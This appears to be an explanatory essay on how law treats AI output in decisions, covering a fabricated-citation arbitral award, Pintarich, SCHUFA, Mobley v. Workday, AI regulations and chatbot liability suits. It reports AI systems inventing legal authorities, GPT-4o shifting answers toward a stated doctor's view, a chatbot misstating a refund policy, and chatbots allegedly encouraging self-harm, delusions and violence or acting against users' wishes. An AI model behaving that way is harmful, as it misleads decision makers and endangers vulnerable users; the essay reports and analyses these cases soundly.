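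These results are the best evidence that a person can stay in charge, but they may not carry over to drafting. A judge who disagrees with a risk score can simply rule differently, while a referee who disagrees with a finished ruling has to write another one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that judges can use details missing from the tool's data, such as signs of remorse, although irrelevant impressions can also sway them.

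Drafting with a model can produce better work when people have the means to check it. In a 2025 trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, law students did six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research tool that retrieved real sources, or without AI. Both AI groups produced better work on the whole and were more productive on five of the six tasks. Some work done with o1-preview contained invented material, but work done with the research tool contained it about as rarely as work done without AI. This supports giving reviewers the sources along with the text. The order of work may also matter, since the clinicians in Lin's follow-up trial did well after assessing each case independently of the model.

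### How the model's role changes the answer

An office can ask a model to recommend a result, give a second opinion, argue against the officer or only sort the evidence. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) examined 113 papers in which language models supported human decisions and identified 17 such roles. Nearly half of the papers combined at least two of them.

They then tested some of these roles on one medical question, whether a radiology report showed a blood clot in the lungs. GPT-4o answered it for 100 reports, half of them from patients who had a clot. The researchers had removed every report that mentioned the medical term, embolism, so the rest were less obvious. In some runs, the prompt included a finding by a doctor or another AI model, which was always positive or always negative, regardless of the report. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

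| GPT-4o's role | Correct out of 100 | Clots missed out of 50 | False alarms out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge an AI model's finding of "no clot" | 87 | 6 | 7 |
| Judge an AI model's finding of "clot" | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| Second opinion after a doctor found "no clot" | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Second opinion after a doctor found "clot" | 94 | 5 | 1 |

When the model gave a second opinion, changing the finding attributed to the doctor changed six of its 100 answers, each time towards the doctor's view. In five of those six cases there was a clot, so a doctor who had missed it would have been falsely reassured. An office that withheld the first opinion from the model would at least know that any agreement was independent.

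The test used one older model and no human decision makers, so it measures only how a role changes the advice a person would get. The difference between the two "judge" rows was not statistically significant. Chappidi and colleagues cite earlier experiments on the effect on people. In one, groups decided more accurately when a model played devil's advocate against an AI recommendation. When the model instead challenged the group's majority, it had little effect on how well the group used the AI's advice. In another, people who saw a case for each possible answer were less likely to trust a wrong explanation, although the model often argued the other side inaccurately.

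A model can influence a decision even when its role sounds minor. Chappidi and colleagues place "data processor", in which the model only cleans or labels information, among the roles that leave people the most control, but they also note that preparing data involves value judgements that affect the result.

### An award that rested on invented cases

In April 2026, a court had to decide whether an arbitrator's signature was enough to make a decision his own. The operator of a care home in Montreal had said that a public health authority owed it about $1.2 million for 23 months in which beds were available but not paid for. Their agreement gave the operator 90 days to file a notice of disagreement, but the operator's association filed one nearly three years after the authority's final refusal. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard both sides for half a day and dismissed the claim as too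 late.

The arbitrator's award cited one article and four rulings to support his own reasoning. Nobody could find the article, and the rulings didn't exist. Three of the rulings were cited as court decisions, but their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. The law firm Mayer Brown's commentary, *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), calls it the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning.

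Sheehan annulled the award because the parties had picked this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to have him decide. The result itself may have been lawful. Sheehan rejected the claimants' argument that the 90-day limit was unlawful, noting that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction case. Quebec courts can't reconsider the merits of an arbitration anyway, and even a legally shaky award normally stands. Sheehan also quoted the Court of Appeal's remark that people often don't discover that their first impression was mistaken until they try to write reasons for it. Someone who starts from a finished draft can miss that chance to catch a mistake.

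In the ruling, Sheehan wrote that decision makers may use research assistants, clerks, and translation and citation aids, and may consult colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for the drafting and nobody else takes control of the reasons. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award*, another law firm's summary, extends the comparison to tribunal secretaries, who assist arbitrators with their cases. Control of the reasoning matters here, regardless of who types the words. The comparison is limited because an arbitrator can ask a clerk where a case came from and expect an honest answer, and a clerk who invented four rulings would probably lose the job, while a model may give a convincing explanation for a case that doesn't exist.

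Sheehan also said that using AI as a drafting tool, or citing a wrong authority, would not always void an award. A court should consider how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how far it affected the result. In this case the invented authorities were central, and a party could reasonably think that checking them would have made the arbitrator reconsider.

Lawyers have interpreted the ruling differently. Blake (2026), in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, takes it to mean that decision makers must write their reasons themselves and may not delegate this to parties, lawyers, staff or AI. Dubreuille (2026), in *No Delegation of Judgment*, says that annulment applies only where AI supplied the legal reasoning and the arbitrator didn't effectively verify it. The two readings are compatible if Blake is describing the arbitrator's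 duty and Dubreuille is describing the consequence of breaching it. Dubreuille's account of the consequence is closer to what Sheehan wrote.

The finding that the arbitrator had delegated his decision is open to more doubt. The health authority argued that, without an expert witness, the court couldn't conclude that he had used AI. Sheehan replied that a civil case requires only proof on the balance of probabilities, and that the fictitious references made delegation the inevitable conclusion. Those references are strong evidence that the arbitrator didn't check his authorities, but weaker evidence that he hadn't made up his own mind, since he could have reached a view at the hearing and then asked a model for support. That would resemble what Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted in Judge Padilla's case, though Padilla disclosed his use of ChatGPT.

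A more serious problem is that an arbitrator who signed without thinking would have left no trace if the model had cited real cases. Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, points out that Quebec's guidelines don't require judges to disclose their use of AI, so a citation that can't be verified is the only reliable sign. That sign will become rarer as models invent fewer cases, even if the people signing are no more careful.

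Canadian law has a test for judges who copy their reasons from others. In *Cojocaru*, a trial judge had copied 321 of 368 paragraphs almost word for word from one side's submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying alone doesn't invalidate a judgment. The losing side must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge didn't consider the issues and decide them independently. Lee thinks a judgment written with AI would probably fail this test. But the presumption favours the judge, and a losing party would struggle to overcome it without an invented citation to point to.

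### What judicial immunity leaves open

In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a Nevada case, a man sued the state judge who had handled his case. He alleged that she had relied wholly on AI for a ruling, "without any discretionary human thought", and so had not performed a judicial act. Gloria Navarro, a federal judge, dismissed the lawsuit in August 2026. Eugene Volokh, who quotes the decision in Reason, notes that it takes no position on whether the allegation is true. The dismissal should therefore not be read as permission to let AI decide.

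Judicial immunity protects judges from lawsuits for damages over their judicial acts, even if they acted wrongly or maliciously. It doesn't apply if the act was not judicial or if the judge clearly lacked all jurisdiction. To decide whether an act is judicial, courts consider whether judges normally do such things, whether it happened in chambers, whether it concerned a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealings with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling is a judicial act however the judge arrived at it.

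Judicial immunity exists to let judges decide cases without fearing that every losing party will sue them. It does not imply approval of the judge's conduct. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court granted immunity to a judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing and without her knowledge.

Navarro's decision settles only that the man can't sue the judge for damages in federal court. It treats the ruling as the judge's own official act, which fits the idea of an authorised decision, but it doesn't establish that she, rather than the model, determined the result. If the allegation were true, the judge would have made an authorised decision whose content came entirely from the model.

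As Volokh explains, the man can still appeal in the state courts, ask a higher court to order a correction, or seek disciplinary action. But an appeal may not examine who did the thinking. In the Quebec case, Sheehan left open whether a court reviewing for legal error could uphold a decision despite a breach of procedure if the decision contained no legal error. If it could, a ruling that no person had thought about could survive on appeal, provided the model got the law right.

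## How does the law tell a tool from a decision maker?

An Australian court held that a letter no official had thought about was not a decision. The EU's highest court has held that a number sent by one company to another can be a decision before anybody acts on it. Each court was interpreting a particular statute, and the consequences of calling something a decision differed. That classification may determine whether people have anything to challenge, can demand an explanation, or can sue the firm that supplied the software.

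None of the leading cases depended on the use of a language model. The Australian letter came from template software, and the number was a credit score. The main American case concerns software that screens job applicants, and the rulings so far don't depend on whether it contains a language model. The judges' reasoning still applies to language models, because it concerns what people did with the output more than how the software produced it.

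### A conclusion in somebody's mind

Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late and owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, about $335,000 of it interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. An officer with the power to waive it discussed the request by phone, entered some details into a program that fills in template letters, and sent the result without reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a single payment of $839,115.43, which it described as a payout figure that included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

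The tax office later said it had sent the letter in error, and in May 2016 it waived only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich went to court. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains his argument that the office had already used its power to waive the interest when it sent the letter, so it could not decide again.

All three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) thought that the letter naturally meant what Pintarich took it to mean, but two of them ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act expressing it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that a senior colleague had to approve any waiver above $75,000, and he hadn't expected the letter to mention interest.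 The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought that such mix-ups would probably be rare. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

Justice Kerr, who dissented, would have considered whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. He compared the case to that of an officer who dictates a letter and signs the typed copy without reading it, missing a typing error. Nobody would let the agency claim afterwards that it had sent no decision. He also thought that the expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since Australian departments already used automated systems to decide cases in bulk.

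The majority's test gives its strangest results where a process is most automated. If software refuses an application and no official considers it, then on a strict reading nobody has refused it, although the applicant still gets no money. The test also conflicts with Austin's account of performatives. In that account, an official who signs a refusal while thinking about something else has still refused the application. Under the majority's reasoning, that official may have decided nothing, and the agency could use the official's inattention to escape a promise.

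The majority accepted that its description of a decision might not suit every legal issue. A parliament can also avoid the problem by passing a law. Kerr cited an Australian statute on business names, which treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own.

Kerr's approach could be expensive for an agency whose software sends out thousands of mistaken waivers, but a letter can count as a decision without being a lawful one. Kerr pointed out that the tax office could have argued that the letter was a legally defective decision that it was free to make again, but chose not to. That argument would have kept attention on what went wrong in the case, whereas the one that won made the outcome depend on what one officer remembered about his own state of mind.

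### How strongly others rely on the output

SCHUFA is a German company that uses statistical methods to estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned a woman down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company to show her the data it held and delete what she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, much as one could argue that a language model only generates text and its users decide what to do with it.

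Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. A German court asked whether a credit score was such a decision, or only the lender's refusal of a loan.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks refused loans to consumers with low scores "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected the applicant significantly, even though a bank still had to act on it.

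The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind its score. The bank might owe the applicant an explanation, but it generally wouldn't have the information to give one.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, questions whether a score is so clearly a decision, and notes that the court relied on a factual finding about how lenders behave. The same score might therefore be a decision when it goes to a bank that always follows it, but only information when it goes to one that doesn't. The firm that calculates the score may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with.

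Frequent agreement with a model is also an unreliable sign that reviewers rely on it. Suppose the model in the invented benefits office suggests 3,000 refusals, of which 300 are wrong, and reviewers accept all the correct ones. Careful reviewers, who catch 80% of the errors, refuse 2,760 of these applicants, or 92%. Hurried reviewers, who catch 20%, refuse 2,940, or 98%. A court that knew only how often reviewers followed the suggestions would struggle to tell careful reviewers from hurried ones.

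The CJEU stressed that the case involved three parties: the applicant, the bank and the scoring company. If the benefits office runs its own model, the gap that worried the judges is smaller, because the office that refuses the applicant also has access to whatever information exists about the model. The court's reasoning fits better if the office buys suggestions from an outside firm that keeps its methods secret.

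### Taking part in the choice

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's platform and got none. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

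US laws against job discrimination apply to an employer and to "any agent" of an employer, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that it was a software vendor and that these laws didn't cover it. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California let the main claims continue. She held that a vendor can be a legal agent if employers hand over to it a function they have traditionally carried out themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

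On Mobley's account, Workday's software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. By contrast, Judge Lin reasoned that a spreadsheet's maker does not take part in choosing whom to hire when an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and remove everyone over forty. Neither does an email provider whose service delivers the rejections.

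She also described a hypothetical case that shows why the law might need to reach vendors. In it, a vendor deliberately sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew. If the law didn't cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

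The participation test is harder to apply to a language model than to a spreadsheet, because the same model can apply the customer's criterion or supply its own, depending on the prompt. An employer who writes "reject anyone without a driving licence" has supplied the criterion, and the model only has to check the application for a licence. An employer who writes "pick the ten most promising" has left the criterion to the model. A vendor that sells one product to both employers would be a toolmaker for the first and perhaps a legal agent of the second. Most prompts are somewhere in between. For example, "reject anyone without relevant experience" gives the model a rule but leaves it to work out what is relevant.

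In June 2026 Judge Lin applied similar reasoning to California's employment discrimination law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by the law firm authors Maatman, Brown and Underwood, quotes her description of the alleged wrong as "material participation" in discriminatory decisions by "an actor (Workday, through its algorithmic decision-making tools)". She rejected Workday's argument that its liability should depend on its customers' liability, relying on a California Supreme Court decision under which a company in Workday's position is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026) reports that the claims can cover applicants nationwide because the company allegedly ran the tools from its California headquarters.

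Williams and Tobin-Miyaji feared that talk of software deciding would let companies escape blame, a concern that divided the two camps at the start. The wording of Judge Lin's June ruling avoids this problem by treating the company as the one taking part and the software as its means of doing so. A court can then recognise that an output had a real effect on who got an interview without treating the software as separately to blame.

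Both rulings decide only whether the claims may continue. Judge Lin had to assume that the plaintiffs' account was true, so neither ruling establishes what Workday's software did to anyone's application. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal one of her earlier rulings before the case ends, according to the legal news outlet Law360's page on the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

### The weight an output carries

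Judge Lin's examples leave out the most common arrangement, in which software recommends and a person makes the final decision. In *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, Chang (2026) argues that the line between tool and decision maker should depend on "decisional weight", meaning how much of the decision the employer has in practice handed over to the software.

A vendor is a legal agent if its software rejects applicants before any person sees their files, but not if it supplies a database with no scoring or filtering. Recommendations fall between these, and Chang would judge them by what recruiters do. If recruiters are formally free to disagree but almost never do, the recommendation carries as much weight as an automatic rejection. If they treat it as one input among several, the vendor only supplies a tool. Chang adds that a recommendation that steers a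 protected group towards rejection may still be a problem even if a recruiter approves it.

Chang uses the same idea to explain the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a journalist chose the prompt, read ChatGPT's answer and realised within ninety minutes that it was false. In Chang's view, the journalist remained the decision maker throughout. By contrast, an employer who lets software screen applicants has handed that role to the software.

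A difficulty for the theory is that a common-law agent acts subject to the control of the person it acts for, and employers can't inspect or direct the inner workings of Workday's tools. Chang replies that the law requires only a *right* of control. Employers can reconfigure a feature, switch it off, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract, even if they rarely do. Similarly, a lawyer is the client's agent even though the client can't direct every professional judgement.

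Workday also argued that a 2024 Supreme Court decision undermined an earlier ruling that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants. The 2024 decision ended judges' duty to defer to government agencies' readings of unclear statutes. HR Dive reports that Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument in March 2026. Chang expects the theory that vendors are legal agents to survive such challenges too, because it depends on the ordinary common-law meaning of "agent" and not on any government agency's guidance.

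Chang's essay is less convincing when it cites agreement among Judge Lin, California's civil rights regulators and the plaintiffs' lawyers as if they were independent sources. The three may well be right, but they were not independent. California's 2025 employment regulations do define an agent as someone who exercises "a function traditionally exercised by the employer", including through an automated system, but Chang notes that the regulators finished their text after Judge Lin's 2024 ruling and that it closely follows her language. The plaintiffs' lawyers were writing a complaint for her court.

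Weight also can't be the whole test, as one of Chang's examples shows. If an employer downloads an open model and runs it without help, the model's publisher is not a legal agent, because the employer never delegated anything to the publisher. This would be true even if the model rejected every applicant automatically. Weight helps show whether the employer has handed over the decision, but a court must also find that the employer handed it to somebody.

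Workday gave its most recent answer in two court filings on November 10, 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, and that each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use its software. Workday concludes that a court would have to judge job by job whether it was a legal agent, which would make a lawsuit on behalf of millions of applicants unworkable.

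Chang's test gives this argument some support. If a vendor's status depends on whether recruiters really consider its recommendations, Workday might be the legal agent of a company whose recruiters never disagree with them and a toolmaker for another company. Judge Lin's broader idea of participation helps the plaintiffs more, because it treats recommending candidates as part of hiring. The court's definition of the group in the age discrimination claim also favours them, since it depends on whether Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" a person, not on what a recruiter did next.

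Workday also says that for most of the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. A rejection alone therefore doesn't show that software rejected the applicant. But the matching outcomes are weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or get no reply. A useful comparison would need rejection rates for similar applicants of different ages, and Workday says that the data it handed over don't include age. Judge Lin will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027.

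### Definitions written in advance

Legislators and regulators write definitions that developers and offices can apply before anyone uses a system, without waiting to see how recruiters behave. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating, on a public authority's behalf, whether people qualify for essential benefits. It also includes helping judges to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts. A system for courts can therefore be high-risk even if it never proposes a result.

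The AI Act makes an exception for a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must be intended for one of four kinds of work:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of something a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
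- preparing for an assessment

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their economic situation. A model that suggests "grant" or "refuse" after examining an applicant's finances would almost certainly be high-risk for this reason alone.

The boundary is less clear for systems that handle documents. The Act's introductory text lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and treats searching and processing text as possible preparatory work. Yet in the invoice workflow that Tang and colleagues examined, the details a model extracted largely determined where each invoice went. An asylum summary that omits a date may affect the outcome more than a recommendation that the caseworker distrusts. Such a system could still fail the exception's general condition about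 material influence, but a developer who reads only the examples might miss that condition.

US federal agencies' use of AI is governed by a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It classes AI as high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The word "a" allows a decision to have more than one principal basis, and a human signature doesn't by itself take a system outside the definition. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, so they don't have to measure the AI's influence in every case.

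The government's cancellation of humanities grants in 2025 shows how hard the measurement can be. ChatGPT's answers supplied many of the stated reasons, but DOGE might have cancelled many of those grants anyway. The definition doesn't specify whether the basis for a decision is the reasons recorded in the file or the reasons officials actually acted on.

California's privacy regulator uses a narrower definition in rules that took effect in January 2026, and businesses must comply with the provisions on automated decisions by January 2027. The definition covers technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. "Substantially replaces" means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant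 information, and have the authority to change the decision.

Someone who approves refusals without opening the files doesn't meet these conditions, so the technology remains covered. But a business can take its technology out of the definition by employing a competent reviewer, even if the output still strongly affects what that reviewer does. An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology that substantially *facilitated* a human decision, but the regulator dropped that part. California's employment regulations, by contrast, cover systems that make an employment decision or help a person make one. A hiring tool with a careful human reviewer can therefore be covered by the employment regulations but not by the other California rules.

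Under Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a system was high-risk if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision, such as one about a job, housing or an essential government service. To qualify as a substantial factor, an output had to assist in making the decision and be capable of altering the result. This was a low bar, because almost any recommendation that somebody reads can alter a result.

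The 2024 Act exempted systems that converse in natural language to give information, make recommendations or answer questions, provided that a usage policy banned discriminatory or harmful content. The exemption seems to adopt the text-generator view, but it didn't apply if the system made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. It added almost nothing, because a chatbot that met neither condition wasn't high-risk in the first place. In practice, the Act didn't treat conversation alone as a decision, but it still covered chatbots whose output helped to settle one.

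Colorado's legislature replaced the Act in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, which applies from January 2027, covers automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision. Like the old Act, it covers some systems that leave the final choice to a person. Its scope will depend largely on how courts distinguish material influence from the ordinary influence of any document in a file.

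### The four offices under each test

Staff at the invented benefits office may use the same model but ignore its suggestions, check them carefully, check them in a hurry, or let refusals go out automatically. Several of the tests would not legally apply to such an office, because *Mobley* is about employment, California's privacy rules cover businesses, and the federal memorandum covers only federal agencies. The table applies their reasoning by analogy to show whether each test would treat the model, or its supplier, as more than a tool.

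| Test | Suggestions ignored | Careful review | Hurried review | Automatic refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reliance (SCHUFA) | No | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| Participation (*Mobley*) | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Decisional weight (Chang) | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US federal "principal basis" | No | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| California privacy rules | No | No | Depends on the reviewers | Yes |
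| Colorado's 2024 Act | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Colorado's new wording would probably give the same answers as the old wording for these four offices. The answers for *Mobley* assume that the model uses its own judgement about who qualifies. If the model only applied an income limit set by the office, the supplier would look more like the maker of Judge Lin's spreadsheet, even where refusals go out automatically.

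*Pintarich* concerns whether the office has made a decision at all. Under the majority's test, an officer who reads a suggestion and agrees with it has made a decision, however quickly. In the office that issues refusals automatically, nobody reaches a conclusion about the individual case, so there may be no decision unless a statute provides for one. That office is the only one that every test in the table would cover, yet it is the one most likely to have made no decision under the majority's test. Kerr would probably find a decision in all four offices, because each applicant receives an official letter that looks like a refusal.

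The careful office produces the most disagreement, partly because the laws have different aims, and a single definition of "decision" would serve one of them badly. The office's reviewers still let 60 of the 300 wrong refusals through, and if most of those 60 applicants were disabled, there would be good reason to examine the model under an anti-discrimination law. There is less reason to apply a rule meant to guarantee that a competent person considers each case, because in this office one already does.

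Most of the tests depend on how the hurried office's reviewers behave, which an applicant has almost no way to find out. The refusal letter looks the same whether the officer spent an hour on the file or three seconds. The AI Act largely avoids this problem by classifying systems by their purpose, but it therefore also covers a model whose suggestions nobody uses. Under California's approach, the office might move outside the definition without changing the model, by halving its reviewers' caseload and giving them the files. If its budget shrank the following year, it could fall within the definition again without any applicant noticing.

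## What level of care does each role require?

A language model can harm people without making decisions about them, so companies owe some care even when only a reader can act on the output. Lawsuits over a false accusation, a wrong answer about air fares and several deaths have begun to test how much care companies owe.

### A false accusation that the reader doubted

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl used ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary wrongly included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

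OpenAI's defence came close to treating ChatGPT as purely a text generator. According to Knowing Machines, a research project on AI, the company suggested that ChatGPT's outputs can't really be statements of fact because they are "probabilistic". It also called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool" and pointed to terms of use that make users responsible for the text. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes Walters's reply that OpenAI was "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who passes on a story while admitting that it may be untrue.

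In May 2025, Georgia judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI, for reasons set out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025). Riehl had seen the warnings about errors and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the accusation as fact. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently and conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. He also argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to invent things. Cason replied that this standard would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took.

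The ruling in Walters v. OpenAI doesn't free OpenAI from a duty of care. OpenAI won partly because its expert described extensive efforts to reduce errors and Walters didn't challenge that evidence. Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that courts will apply to it. He adds that if warnings are always enough, no plaintiff can win a case like this.

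Warnings protect the reader better than they protect the person described. Suppose a summary in a benefits office wrongly says that an applicant has a fraud conviction. A notice on the caseworker's screen that summaries may contain errors helps the applicant only if the caseworker checks the claim.

### A wrong answer about a refund

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot's reply was that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that they could not. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 (Canadian) for two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the refund.

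In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. He called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website", that the airline had to take reasonable care to make the whole site accurate, and that customers didn't have to check one part of it against another. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

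Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply to any chatbot a company offers as a source of information about its services. Unlike Riehl, who distrusted what he read, Moffatt reasonably believed what the chatbot told him. A company that invites customers to ask its chatbot about refunds will find it hard to argue that they should have ignored the answer.

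People who get bad advice from a government office may have less protection. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired US Navy employee had relied on an official's wrong advice about how much he could earn without losing his disability benefits. The Supreme Court held that he couldn't recover the lost payments, because the government may pay out federal money only as a statute allows. If a benefits office's chatbot gives an applicant the wrong appeal deadline, the applicant may likewise have no remedy, so the office has more reason to check the chatbot's answers beforehand.

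### Speech or product?

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI app, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had become attached to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. The companies argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the chatbot's output.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue in May 2025. The Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she said product law could cover defects in the app but not "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and of ways to report a problem.

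Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction illusory because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it does. He also thinks words strung together are speech by definition. His first objection is weaker for a missing age check, which a company could add without changing any conversation, than for a model designed to flatter its users, since that design appears only in its words.

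The plaintiffs used the argument from training to increase the company's liability. Their lawyer, Meetali Jain, told MLex that chatbots' words lack "the kind of expressive intent" found in a book or a song. If nobody is expressing anything, there is less reason to protect the output as somebody's speech. FIRE (2025), a free-speech group, replied that without protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. FIRE's concern is for users, whose interest in receiving information doesn't depend on whether the model means anything.

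The case ended before a higher court could rule on any of this. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this and other families' suits, on undisclosed terms and without admitting liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. According to an analysis from AEI, a US think tank, if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most such claims will fail unless the plaintiffs can prove incitement to violence. The law would then be close to Mill's rule about the mob.

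### The suits over self-harm

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, argues that ChatGPT was a defective product, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under this theory, called strict product liability, a maker can be liable for a dangerous defect even if it was careful. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Insurance Journal (2025) reports OpenAI's claims that Raine had shown risk factors for several years before using ChatGPT and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These responses are evidence that ChatGPT's safety training partly worked, but the family could also use them to argue that the system detected the danger more than 100 times and kept the conversation going.

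Raine's case is one of twelve that a California court coordinated in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The litigation was still under way on December 1, 2026 (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). A separate case about a man who killed his mother and then himself is continuing in federal court after a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause it (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

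Other plaintiffs say that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one victim's widow is contesting that defence.

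On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The complaints describe ChatGPT encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. They also describe agents that act against their users' wishes, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of agents.

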